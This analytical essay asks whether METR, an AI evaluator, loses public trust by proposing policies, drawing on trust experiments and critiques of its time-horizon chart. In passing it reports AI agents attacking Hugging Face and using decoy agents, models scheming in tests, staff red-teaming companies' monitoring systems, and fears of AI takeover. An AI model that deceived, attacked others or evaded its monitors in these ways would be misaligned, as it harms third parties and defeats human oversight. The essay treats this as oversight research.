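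Participants also rated Wilson's motives. Whenever he made a proposal, they were more likely to think he wanted to persuade people, but they did not seem to hold this against him. For flu and climate change, those who thought he wanted to persuade people found him more credible. In all four topics, those who thought he wanted to promote himself found him less credible. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the beliefs may not have caused the difference in trust. If they did, METR risks less credibility by arguing openly for a safeguard than by recommending more of the work it does itself.

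Nobody answered Wilson, but a real evaluator that proposes a rule can expect opponents to tell the public why they shouldn't trust the evaluator.

### Scientists who take sides between parties

In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for US president. The following summer, Zhang told about half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and showed the rest a message about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement caused a drop of 0.85 standard deviations in trust that Nature was well informed, and of 0.63 in trust that it was unbiased. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose.

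The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. Of the Trump supporters who had not heard about the endorsement, 37% asked for Nature's article, compared with about 23% of those who had. Trump supporters who had heard about it also trusted American scientists in general less, though this effect was much smaller (0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations). Nature gained little, since the endorsement barely changed participants' opinions of the candidates.

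Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by Nature very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure of one. An evaluator that makes its policy views well known would surprise fewer people with its next proposal, so it might lose less trust at that point. But people who already expected Nature to take sides may have trusted it less to begin with, so openness could make the loss happen earlier without reducing it.

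Zhang questioned people only once and could not say how long the effect lasted. He also did not test whether Nature would have lost as much trust by criticizing Trump without endorsing Biden. An evaluator that criticizes a government's AI policy without supporting a party would be in that untested position.

Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, studied weaker signs of party loyalty. They showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics with political posts adapted from real ones. Participants found moderate Democrats 7% less credible than neutral academics, and moderate Republicans 9% less credible. They found strong Democrats 11% less credible and strong Republicans 39% less credible. A second sample of 2,000 people gave similar results. A sample of 135 journalists also found Republicans less credible, by 33%, but the 5% difference they showed for Democrats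 could have been chance. Alabrese and colleagues attributed this to the large number of liberals among the journalists.

In a further test, the researchers separated a scientist's party from the subject of the research. Republicans found economists less credible when they shared politically charged research that conflicted with Republicans' own views, and Democrats found economists more credible when the research agreed with theirs. An evaluator can therefore lose credibility with some readers by publishing a finding that conflicts with their views, even if it makes no policy proposals.

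The researchers also asked 128 scientists to guess how large the penalty for political posts would be, and the scientists guessed too high. If AI evaluators make the same mistake, they may keep quiet about policy more often than they need to.

### What people say they want

Surveys of public opinion measure what role people think scientists should have, not how they react to a particular scientist. In 2021 Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed about 900 people in Germany and the United States. One of her co-authors wrote in Scientific American that most respondents wanted climate scientists to be more active in politics. About 70% of the Germans and 74% of the Americans wanted climate scientists to advocate specific policies.

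Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) asked 71,922 people similar questions for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. In most countries, most people trusted scientists and agreed that scientists should be more involved in society and policymaking. But only 42% thought scientists paid attention to other people's views. Cologna and colleagues warned that distrust among even a small minority could affect how governments use scientific evidence.

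People may want science to guide policy without wanting scientists to take part in politics. *An anchor in troubled times* describes German surveys that asked whether political decisions should rest on science. In September 2019, when the question concerned climate change, 56% of people agreed. By April 2020, when it concerned the coronavirus, 81% did. Yet the view that scientists shouldn't get involved in politics also became more common during the pandemic.

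These answers probably overstate how well people would receive an AI evaluator's proposal for a particular rule. People who like the idea of scientists advocating specific policies may be imagining policies they already support. Kotcher's participants also accepted most of Wilson's advocacy, but not his recommendation of nuclear power.

### Where responsible scaling policies fall

In these experiments, a general call to act does little or no damage to a scientist's credibility. The effect of recommending a specific policy depends on the policy, and can even be positive. Supporting a party does much more damage, mainly among people on the other side. Zhang explains the contrast between his results and Kotcher's with a scale proposed by Donner, on which advocacy becomes riskier as it involves more of the scientist's own values. Telling people how to vote is near the riskier end of that scale.

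METR's 2023 proposal belongs in the middle because it recommended specific steps for companies but did not support a party. Some of these steps, such as testing for dangerous abilities and guarding a model's weights against theft, seem relatively uncontroversial. The recommendation that companies be ready to pause is harder to place. Few people outside the field had an opinion about such pauses in 2023, but the subject has since become more contentious. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies asked the US government in July 2026 to plan for a coordinated slowdown, and that investors dismissed the idea as an attempt by the leading companies to capture regulation. METR's unchanged proposal may therefore pose a greater risk to its reputation now than it did in 2023.

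Proposing RSPs probably did little or no damage to METR's credibility with the general public, and far less than endorsing a party would have. RSPs are fairly clearly not partisan. The size of any damage is much less certain, because METR differs from Dr Wilson in ways that the experiments didn't examine. METR is an organization, and it has worked on the same policies for years. Its most important readers are officials, journalists and AI developers rather than members of an online survey panel. Unlike Wilson's readers, a developer that would have to delay a product because of a test result also has a financial reason to question whoever ran the test.

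METR's proposal also uses the kind of measurement METR does to help decide what happens next. Wilson recommended nuclear power, but nothing he measured would have triggered the building of a plant. People might object more strongly to a measurer whose results would trigger the policy it recommends, or they might consider that measurer especially well qualified to write the policy.

### How politicians and the press have used METR's findings

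None of these experiments tested an AI evaluator. The most relevant evidence on METR is how people use its work. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 gave several people a reason to use it.

In September 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand information about the attack. In the letter, which appears in his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), he relied on METR's report to describe how the agents planned to "sacrifice" some of their number as decoys. He described METR and Redwood Research as independent auditors and showed no concern that METR had proposed policies. He complained that OpenAI might have restricted their access and asked whether it had refused any of their requests.

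Blumenthal also repeated warnings from safety researchers, including some who had worked on the investigation, that design changes in OpenAI's newest model could make similar investigations harder in future. He therefore accepted both findings and warnings from the same people. But he was easy to persuade, because he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill that would require developers to submit information about advanced systems to the government before deploying them. He used the investigation to argue for that bill. A better test would be how an official who opposed such a bill responded to the same report.

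Platformer, a technology newsletter, also took METR's findings as fact. Its columnist corrected his earlier account of the agents' motive and argued that the findings strengthened the case for a slowdown. In the same column, he quoted an essay by Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who felt that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. He identified this as her personal view, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a METR finding. An evaluator's reputation may depend on what its staff write elsewhere as well as on its official proposals.

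People who want very different things use METR's time-horizon chart. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that techno-optimists use it to claim that human-level AI is close, while people worried about safety use it as evidence of approaching disaster. Two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of AI agents on long tasks the one exponential curve to bet on, and cited METR's tracking of it. Since both investors and campaigners use the chart, METR's policy work does not seem to have made it useful to only one camp.

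This is still weaker evidence of trust than it looks. Investors in AI and campaigners who want to slow it down disagree about policy, but both already believe that AI is improving fast, and the chart supports that belief. Zhang cites economic models in which people judge a source's quality by how well its messages fit what they already think. On those models, both camps could trust METR because its findings match their views. It is harder for METR to win the trust of people who think AI progress is exaggerated.

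OpenAI's decision to bring in METR suggests that METR's policy work had not made it unacceptable to developers. But a company can discount an evaluator's report in private, and an official who distrusts METR can just never cite it. Neither would show up in letters or newspaper columns, so these cases can't show how much trust METR has lost.

### Criticism of the time-horizon chart

The chart does have severe critics. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it has too many compounding errors to support any meaningful conclusion. His main objections concern the people METR paid to attempt the tasks, since their times determine how "long" each task is:

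- METR recruited them mostly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin estimates that there were only about three successful attempts per task.
- They earned $50 to $100 an hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. METR offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus.
- They often lacked relevant experience. On problems from METR's own software, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.
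- METR's published confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, so they leave out this source of error.

Witkin also found that about a third of the task groups he could identify had public solutions, which the AI systems might have memorized. No system succeeded on more than 30% of the "messier" half of METR's tasks, which most resemble real work.

Defenders of the chart reply that the trend matters more than the exact times. If every time is too long by the same factor, the rate of growth stays the same. Witkin answers that the errors probably vary with the length of the task. Suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks, but a task it puts at five hours would take an expert one hour. Going from one minute to five hours takes about 8.2 doublings, while reaching one hour takes only 5.9. A measured doubling time of seven months would then become almost ten, which is substantially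 slower but still fast. The correction could be smaller, because the times for short tasks may be inflated too. METR found that people spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Witkin doesn't mention METR's policy proposals. He accuses METR of misleading communication and complains that people easily accept weak research when it lends rigour to a popular story. But he makes his case from METR's own papers and data, and he credits METR with disclosing several of the problems. A reader can check his points without forming an opinion about what METR wants. The errors he describes mostly make AI look more capable, so someone who already suspected METR of wanting to alarm people could see a pattern in them. Most of them can also be explained by the time and money it would have taken to test hundreds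 of suitable experts.

METR could answer this criticism with better measurements, for example by timing more people with the right experience and paying them a fixed sum. Giving up policy work would not improve the chart. A reader who distrusts METR's motives, however, might be reassured if it gave up policy work but remain suspicious of a much better study. Estimating how much policy proposals hurt METR's credibility therefore requires setting aside the doubts that its methods would have raised anyway.

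### An experiment on AI evaluators

Researchers could measure any loss of credibility more directly by adapting the studies of scientists. They would describe a fictional evaluator and one of its findings to participants, varying only what they say about its policy work. One group would hear nothing about policy work. Each of the other groups would learn that the evaluator had either asked for better access to AI systems, proposed safeguards without a pause, proposed a policy that included a pause, or campaigned for a bill that only one party supported.

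Half of each group would read that a model was dangerous, and half that it was safe. If people suspect the evaluator of exaggerating danger, its proposal should make them doubt only the alarming result. If they dislike advocacy itself, they should doubt both results.

The researchers would ask participants how accurate and impartial they thought the finding was. They could also let participants choose between the evaluator's full report and one from another organization, much as Zhang offered articles from different sources. Some participants should see an opponent attack the evaluator's motives, because real evaluators face opponents. A second survey a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

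Detecting a loss of trust as large as the one from compulsory flu shots would take roughly 250 people for each of the ten versions, or 2,500 in all. Comparing the penalties for alarming and reassuring findings would take about twice as many, and detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would take more than six times as many. The public is large enough to supply these samples, but there are far fewer legislative aides who work on AI, or people who make release decisions at AI developers, so each of them would have to judge several invented evaluators.

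Even then, the result might not apply to METR. Participants may rely heavily on an invented evaluator's policy views because it has no past work to judge. Someone who has read METR's reports for years has much more evidence to judge it by.

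## The case against staying neutral

An evaluator that stays out of policy may keep the trust of more people, but staying out also has drawbacks. Three critics have described them and recommend quite different remedies. One wants evaluators to measure different things, and another wants them to give up evaluation and campaign instead. The third, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, wants evaluators to stick to testing but thinks somebody has to turn their results into recommendations.

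### Who acts on a capability figure

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay from June 2026, argues that METR's time-horizon chart has probably made AI more dangerous. The writer had worked on several capability evaluations, made one of the tasks in METR's test suite, and is now less proud of that work. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A neutral capability figure mainly helps people who are ready to act on it.
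2. AI companies, their suppliers and investors are readier to act on news of rapid progress than the general public is.
3. They profit from faster progress, while everybody else bears most of the risk.
4. Publishing the figure therefore tends to speed up AI development and increase the risk.

The main evidence is the post in which the two Sequoia partners extended METR's trend to predict agents that could reliably do a day of expert work by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. The essay also cites an article in The Atlantic that used the chart as evidence against an AI bubble, and an OpenAI employee who called it a "load bearing institution" for the world's stock markets. The writer admits this is not a complete survey and that governments seem to learn from the chart too.

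The essay compares the chart to Moore's law, the prediction that computer chips would keep improving at an exponential rate. Gordon Moore, who founded a chip company, later said that the industry had accepted this rate as the one to keep up with, which made it "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". A commenter replied that METR's chart, published in March 2025, could not have influenced models released before then. The commenter also thought AI progress follows scaling laws that don't depend on anyone's will.

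The dates show that the trend began without the chart, but not that the chart had no effect later. The point about scaling laws is weaker. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher Rein sees the trend as closer to an economic model than an ordinary benchmark, because it depends on how much competing companies spend. If he is right, a chart that attracts investment could help continue the trend it describes. However, the essay infers from investors quoting the chart that it increased investment, and they might have invested just as much without it.

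In another discussion, a METR researcher who was not speaking for the organization had answered a similar worry. The researcher said that AI companies already believed in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, and were openly aiming for it. The public did not believe in it, so the chart gave the public information that the companies already had. The researcher argued that if the chart had mainly driven investment in self-improvement, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, customers would be choosing products by time horizon, and company roadmaps would include time horizon targets. Someone at an AI company added that the company's interest in long tasks had nothing to do with METR's benchmark.

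This is a good answer to the fear that companies are chasing the chart, but it is less convincing about investors, who may not have known what the companies believed. The researcher also defended publishing the chart on the grounds that METR helps the public use the information by talking to policymakers and helping companies write RSPs. The case for publishing a neutral chart therefore rested partly on policy work that is not neutral.

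Investors can act on a chart showing that time horizons are growing quickly, but officials who want to set a limit also need to know how long a time horizon is too long. Rein said that METR would be much more concerned at about 40 hours, or a week of work, because people might then delegate weeks of research to AI systems. But he called this a rough heuristic, and METR's trial with programmers had made him less sure of it.

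The essay would have METR keep measuring, but it favors measurements that imply how companies should build AI, such as monitorability evaluations, which test how easily people or other AI systems can notice a model misbehaving. A bad score implies that the developer should make the model easier to monitor. METR already does some work of this kind. It reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses, and that another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which the companies could then fix.

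Investors could use these results too, since businesses may prefer to buy agents they can monitor. But the results would at least reward a company for making its product safer. The drawback is that readers are less likely to notice when an evaluator chooses a measurement for its effect on policy than when it proposes a rule. An evaluator that did this without explaining its choice would come close to what Pielke calls stealth advocacy.

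### Extinction and the burden of proof

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that wants governments to ban superintelligence, thinks evaluation does more harm than good and should perhaps stop. The adviser's case, made on the forum LessWrong, has four main premises:

1. Test results protect people only if the law stops companies from developing or releasing dangerous systems.
2. There is no such law, and evaluation takes talent and money that could have gone into campaigning for one.
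3. Evaluators avoid saying that AI could cause human extinction, so their organizations suit staff and donors who fear extinction but don't want to say so in public.
4. Evaluators let companies continue until someone shows that a system is dangerous, when companies should have to show that their work is safe.

For the claim about extinction, the adviser searched the evaluators' websites for the word and found no results for AISI, two for METR and one for Apollo Research. METR doesn't use the word on its mission page, but warns there that "humanity could lose control of AI systems" that are more capable than people and have conflicting goals, and that events could move too fast for people to respond once the danger is obvious. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) makes catastrophic loss of control the subject of its risk assessments. METR's 2023 page on RSPs mentioned human extinction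 directly.

METR does not hide its main worry, but its usual term, "loss of control," is vaguer than the adviser's. A senator who reads that term might imagine an unusually bad computer virus. The adviser says from experience that people take evaluators' silence about extinction to mean that nothing is urgent. METR could prevent this misunderstanding by saying how bad it thinks loss of control could get.

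It is harder to check whether evaluators have drawn people away from advocacy. In a separate discussion, another critic said that the plan to combine evaluations with conditional commitments had done more than any other single decision to influence where people in AI safety worked. Someone involved in hiring at METR replied that only two or three of its employees at the time had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. The critic then checked the staff list and recognized about half the names as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. Both could be right, because many people spend years around a field without a full-time job in it. But neither count shows how many employees would otherwise have become campaigners, and people who design coding tasks well may be bad at lobbying.

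The same goes for money. METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and there is little reason to assume they would otherwise have funded a campaign to ban superintelligence. Donors who care mainly about human extinction are a better example for the adviser, because they could more easily have funded one.

Several commenters objected that AI laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. One said that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed, and another pointed out that the EU's code of practice calls for external evaluations. The adviser's premise is therefore too strong, but a narrower version holds, because these laws seldom specify what must happen after a bad test result.

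Another commenter called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because lawmakers find it difficult to require tests that nobody has worked out how to run. They could create a powerful regulator and let it invent the tests later, but that takes more political will. On this view, evaluators prepare for laws that don't exist yet, so the absence of those laws isn't an objection to their work.

The adviser's point about the burden of proof is more serious. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a system can do, and that nobody should rely on them as the main way to keep AI safe. If that is right, a dangerous system may pass every test. When the evidence is inconclusive, a company will carry on unless it has to prove that its system is safe. An evaluator that reports only its findings leaves the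 burden of proof wherever existing rules place it, which at present usually favours the company.

A commenter answered with the history of drug regulation. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The commenter credited this change both to public anger over a drug disaster and to earlier laws that regulators could build on. This history suggests that when the public demands a change, governments can act faster if somebody has already worked out how to test the products. It isn't evidence that test results alone will shift the burden of proof.

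METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also shift a little of the burden of proof to Anthropic, because Anthropic has to argue that its models are safe enough and METR says publicly where the argument fails. But Anthropic has no legal duty to act on METR's criticism.

One reader who thought the adviser had overstated the case offered another argument against neutrality. If an evaluator tells people that a current model can't yet cause some catastrophe, they may relax and later regret that nobody pushed them to take AI more seriously, so it might be more helpful to share mainly alarming information. The reader admitted that this was a shaky basis for decisions. It would also defeat its purpose, because people who knew that an evaluator held back reassuring results would learn much less from its alarming ones.

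### Leicht on the politics of evaluation

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that tests for the gravest risks need political support, both to get funding and to affect policy. Companies will pay for some narrow tests without government help, but tests for the gravest risks have less of a market, so they depend on grants and state contracts. They affect policy only if governments use the results, for example as conditions for releasing a model. Leicht thinks evaluations have won some political support because they have an "air of scientific neutrality", don't offend any camp, and cost industry little.

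He sees four threats to that support:

- The same donors often fund evaluators and the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Opponents can then say that one group is lobbying for the other's income.
- Alarming results about what a model can do attract the most attention. They also suit developers, who benefit when people think their models are powerful.
- People read the same result in opposite ways. If a model schemes after testers give it a goal that rewards scheming, worried readers notice that it schemed, and sceptics notice that the testers set it up.
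- Companies keep releasing models after worrying results. Everyone gets used to this, and the next result has less effect.

Leicht describes the last of these threats as a dilemma. If the results show serious danger now, evaluators should demand that companies stop. If they show only where AI is heading, dramatic publicity about them will make later warnings less believable. Leicht wrote when OpenAI's o1 was new, and he thought the second description was correct. He feared that people would later point out that evaluators had worried about o1, that OpenAI had released it anyway, and that nothing terrible had happened. The choice between the two descriptions has been less clear since the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents harmed a real company.

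Leicht wants evaluations to end more often in a definite recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, and to state whether the result concerns the current model or future ones. But the recommendation need not come from the evaluator. He would prefer evaluators to become stricter, less mission-driven commercial companies, while government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the evaluation business decide what to test and argue for rules.

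This implies that an evaluator weakens the reputation that made its work politically useful when it enters a policy fight. Opponents can attack its motives, and if it is arguing for more evaluation, they can also point out that it could gain income from it. Leicht therefore criticizes neutrality only in a limited sense. He accepts neutral evaluators but thinks they will lose influence if nobody says what should follow from their results.

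*Evaluation as a Cooperation-Enabling Tool* uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to argue that evaluation is much less useful alone than in combination with commitments, penalties or a record of how companies have behaved. If a company would release its model whatever a test showed, and nobody else would respond to the result, the test can't affect what happens.

The best reply to Leicht is that his remedy has problems of its own. A commercial evaluator would depend on its customers, as financial auditors do, and auditors tend to be too lenient with theirs. This would matter less if the customers were government institutes, but evaluators would then depend on governments that might not want bad news. A separate body would also need people who understand the tests well enough to draw conclusions from them, and many of those people already work for evaluators.

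### Silence as a policy choice

All three critics come close to arguing more generally that an evaluator still takes part in policy when it says nothing. Without a new rule, the developer decides what to do about a danger, and an evaluator that could help change this but doesn't is helping to leave the decision with the developer.

As it stands, the argument that silence amounts to support is too broad. Almost every expert stays silent on some policy they could speak about, and it would be odd to say that they support every policy they never mention. An evaluator may reasonably think that other people are better at politics and will do that work, but this defence depends on somebody doing it. If nobody does, the evaluator can't claim that its silence made no difference, even if it didn't intend to favour the developer.

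An evaluator's silence can also mislead people. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and expect an evaluator to call for action 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and never if it is safe. If the evaluator says nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 2%. If they know that the evaluator never calls for action, they should keep their estimate at 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why an evaluator that occasionally speaks about policy is more likely to mislead people by its silence than one that never does.

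METR occasionally comments on policy. In 2025 it advised the White House to prepare for rules that might require companies to report large training runs and accept external oversight of their safety plans. Because METR sometimes takes positions, readers can infer more from the subjects it leaves out. Its May 2026 review did not discuss Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. A reader could have concluded that METR didn't mind, when METR may have thought the subject lay outside the review.

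Readers usually can't tell why an evaluator is quiet. It may value neutrality, but it may also have signed a confidentiality agreement or be afraid of losing access to a company's models. The ControlAI adviser claims that insiders have admitted to this fear. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in November 2026 shows that the fear doesn't always keep evaluators quiet. An evaluator could reduce the confusion by stating in each report which questions it chose not to answer and which it was not free to answer.

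### When nobody acts on a serious finding

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious risk, publishes it, and no official acts. The critics would give it different advice:

| Position | What the evaluator does | Cost at the next finding |
|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | Publishes the evidence and answers questions | Officials have already ignored one warning and may ignore the next more easily |
| Measure what implies a remedy | Tests the safeguards that should have prevented the danger, and tests them again after the developer changes them | It has less time to look for dangers that have nothing to do with those safeguards |
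| Campaign openly | Says that AI could cause extinction and calls for a ban | Developers may refuse access, and opponents will say it found what it wanted to find |
| Separate testing from recommendations | States whether the danger is present or future, and another body says what to do | If the other body is slow or says nothing, the finding again has no consequence |

The Hugging Face attack was a partial test, and officials responded mostly with questions. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, and that the chance of a safety law before the November election looked remote. METR had asked for independent investigations and wider access, but not for a pause or a ban.

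Other people used METR's work to go further. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the attack to a plane crash and said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the investigation as OpenAI had done. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quoted him and called for a regulator that could force companies to hand over evidence. This partly supports Leicht's view that someone else can make the recommendation. However, a columnist and a policy group have no official role in deciding what to do about a finding, and a company can ignore them as easily as it can ignore an evaluator.

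Open campaigning would have put the most at risk here. METR and Redwood learned about the agents' reasoning from transcripts that OpenAI chose to supply, and OpenAI would have had little reason to supply them to groups campaigning to ban its main product. The ControlAI adviser, who found public warnings by leading experts more useful than technical results, might accept this loss. But campaigners would then have to rely on companies' own accounts of such incidents. A call for a ban is also more contentious than the general calls to act that, in experiments, did little harm to trust in scientists.

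Testing the safeguards costs less, and METR did this at OpenAI in October. It works best when the developer wants to fix the problem. If the developer refuses, the evaluator has only a more precise finding that nobody acts on.

An evaluator can start campaigning even after years of neutrality, but it would struggle to regain a reputation for neutrality afterward. This is a reason to wait, but it applies equally after every finding, so an evaluator that always follows it will never campaign. It could instead decide in advance what would lead it to take a position. For example, it could announce that it will publicly recommend a response if it finds a system able to evade its developer's monitoring and no official has responded within three months.

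METR asked developers to do something similar in 2023, by naming their limits and responses before they ran the tests. Readers would know that the evaluator had not invented its rule to suit a particular result. But the evaluator would face a version of the pressure Holden Karnofsky felt at Anthropic, because a bad result would commit it to a public fight it might prefer to avoid.

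## How METR draws the line

METR has published rules about how it presents findings, whose money it accepts and what its staff may say about AI companies. None of these rules forbids it to recommend policies, so its testimony, letters and posts give a better idea of how far it will go in recommending them.

### Explaining without persuading

In 2026 Beth Barnes, who led METR when it was still called ARC Evals, informally described its strategy. METR tries to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are, and does the research it needs to keep doing this well. She said it should be "boring and neutral and straightforward" and "aim to explain not persuade".

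Barnes also described how this might do some good. If politicians one day become much more willing to act on AI, METR could help them choose a better-informed response. It can also find weaknesses that companies have missed in their own safeguards, and make it more likely that companies disclose serious incidents and that somebody analyses them well. She thinks the world is better off with an independent expert organization that can advise it and act as a counterbalance to AI companies.

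As a counterbalance to AI companies, METR can't be neutral in every sense. Barnes describes neutrality as a way of speaking, so METR can still hold views about what companies should do and give advice. Of the five degrees of policy work, only campaigning for a bill clearly conflicts with this kind of neutrality.

The rule is hard to apply to recommendations, because anyone who gives reasons for a recommendation is both explaining and persuading. One practical test is how the writer treats opposing reasons. Suppose METR recommends that developers report every serious incident to the government. To explain the proposal fully, METR would also have to mention what the reports would cost, what confidential information they might expose, and why a sensible official might oppose them. Someone who only wanted to persuade could leave these out.

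In its August 2025 notes on communication, METR accepted that there can be a place for "advocacy-shaped" strategies, but said it generally puts accuracy, integrity and rigor first, even when this reduces its influence. It wants its research to convince its own staff and an "intelligent, informed and sceptical audience", and it avoids evaluations that would stir strong emotions if its staff don't consider them meaningful. This would rule out staging a demonstration to frighten senators, though METR could still report a frightening result from a sound test.

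Those notes from METR are about findings and give less guidance on recommendations. People can check the claim that AI slowed down a group of programmers against the trial data, but data alone can't show whether a government should prepare security requirements, because that also depends on how much risk people will accept and what they would give up to reduce it. Good advice requires an accurate account of the evidence, but that doesn't settle whether METR should give the advice.

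METR also chooses its research with decisions in mind. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR said that its work on capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment would all feed directly into companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. It also employs policy staff. One of them works with Barnes on METR's strategy and has experience of US policy on AI and other new technologies, according to METR's page *Rox Heston*. Policy considerations can therefore affect what METR studies even when its report makes no recommendations.

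### Money, access and confidentiality

METR says its highest priority is that its assessments of companies are accurate and impartial. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in the relevant reports. The accountants' code is stricter because it sometimes requires an accountant to turn down work. METR's promise is easier to keep, but there is also a practical case for it because few organizations could replace METR, whereas a company can usually find another accountant.

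The promise concerns METR's assessments of companies. In its public summary, METR doesn't say what it would do about a conflict that came from a policy it had helped to design. Its rules about money are more specific:

| Source | What METR accepts |
|---|---|
| AI companies | No funding, and no payment for risk assessments |
| Employees of frontier AI companies | No donations made by them or at their direction |
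| Free use of companies' models | Yes, for evaluations, research and engineering |
| European AI Office | Payment for technical assistance, a small part of METR's income |
| UK AI Security Institute | Funding |
| Foundations and other individuals | Donations, which provide most of METR's income |

METR has tightened its rule on donations from employees of AI companies. In 2025 it was still open to these donations if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding, so almost half of its money could have come from people whose pay and shares depended on the companies it tested. The current rule removes most of this problem, but as worded it doesn't cover someone who has left a company and still owns shares in it.

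METR still accepts free use of AI companies' models. Companies normally charge by the token, a small unit of text, and agents working on long tasks can use a great many tokens. Several companies have given METR free access for research even when it wasn't testing a particular model. METR has listed this access among its conflicting incentives. It could pay the ordinary price for public models, which would make it less dependent on the companies' goodwill. But an evaluator can't buy access to a model before its release, so a company could still punish METR by refusing to provide it.

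METR and AI companies also compete for the same researchers. In its 2025 appeal for donations, METR said it was struggling to expand partly because the companies offered such high pay. A METR researcher who hopes to work at an AI company later has some reason not to offend it, and rules about donations can't remove that incentive.

METR's contract with the European AI Office ties it to a regulator. The office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, and METR advises it on assessing the risk of losing control of them. METR could therefore help shape the methods the office uses to judge companies METR also tests. A company that objects to those methods might see METR as siding with the regulator. METR might also hesitate to criticise an office that pays it, though the contract's small size limits this pressure.

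METR's confidentiality rules limit how much of its policy work outsiders can see. In February 2026 METR described six levels of secrecy, from public information to information shared only among the people on a project. It applies them to its relationships with AI companies, its funding and its policy work, as well as to unreleased models, and it keeps sensitive policy projects separate within the organization. A company would be unlikely to consult METR about an unfinished safety policy if the whole staff could read it, so some of this secrecy has nothing to do with influence. But it means that METR's publications are an incomplete record of its advice.

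Under the same rules, staff who talk about AI developers should rely only on public information and make clear that they are doing so. Except in official communication, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that a company has nothing close to a certain capability. They may compare two companies' models using METR's results, or say that a company's frontier safety policy lacks a component "which we recommend".

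That last example fits awkwardly with METR's caution in presenting its collection of companies' policies and its example frameworks, which it says are not recommendations. METR evidently still has opinions about what a frontier safety policy should contain, and under the rule, staff can express them as long as the comparison is specific and anyone can check it.

METR has had to negotiate its access with each company. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* argued that third-party evaluators needed formal arrangements with firm commitments on access. By 2026 METR had formal terms for some projects, and only some of those terms let a company veto publication.

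### Advice to the White House

METR's letter of March 2025 on the US government's AI Action Plan gives the fullest view of its policy preferences after the RSP proposal of 2023. The government had asked for suggestions, and METR made both condition and consequence proposals:

| What METR recommended to the government | Kind of proposal |
|---|---|
| Set standards for how and when developers measure dangerous capabilities | Condition |
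| Have developers report training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability | Condition |
| Have developers publish some results of their tests for critical capabilities | Condition |
| Let the US AI Safety Institute review developers' risk plans | Condition |
| Collect data on how far AI is automating research | Condition |
| Fund research into ways of showing that a system is safe | Condition |
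| Prepare security requirements that rise with a system's capabilities | Consequence |
| Be ready to review much larger systems before their development, if tests suggest an imminent risk | Consequence |
| Help developers improve their security if they ask | Neither |

Six of these nine recommendations concern what people need to measure or judge the risk. The two proposals about consequences work like an RSP, except that government officials would impose the requirements instead of relying on a company's promise. A worrying test result would lead to stricter security or closer review.

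METR based the advice on three concerns: AI systems were becoming more autonomous, they were getting better at AI research, and they might acquire goals their developers hadn't intended. To support the second, it cited its own test of research engineering, on which AI systems had matched the 37th percentile of human experts. It also extrapolated its time-horizon trend to predict that AI systems would complete month-long tasks within five years.

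The letter only partly meets the test of explaining both sides. METR acknowledged some drawbacks, such as the delay to users when a harmless system spends too long in testing. It wanted to spare smaller developers, and it introduced many suggestions with "consider". But it did not compare its programme with rival approaches, such as making developers liable for harm or leaving them alone. Pielke's honest broker would have set out those alternatives. METR acted here as an issue advocate, though an open and fairly restrained one, and the government's question would have been hard to answer without recommending something.

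Some of the advice also went well beyond what METR measures. METR suggested that the government and large computing companies might jointly develop highly secure hardware and data centers. It relied on a framework from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for security levels. That was sensible, because measuring how well an AI agent writes software doesn't make METR an expert on protecting data centers from spies. An official could still give the suggestion extra weight because it came in the same letter as METR's test results.

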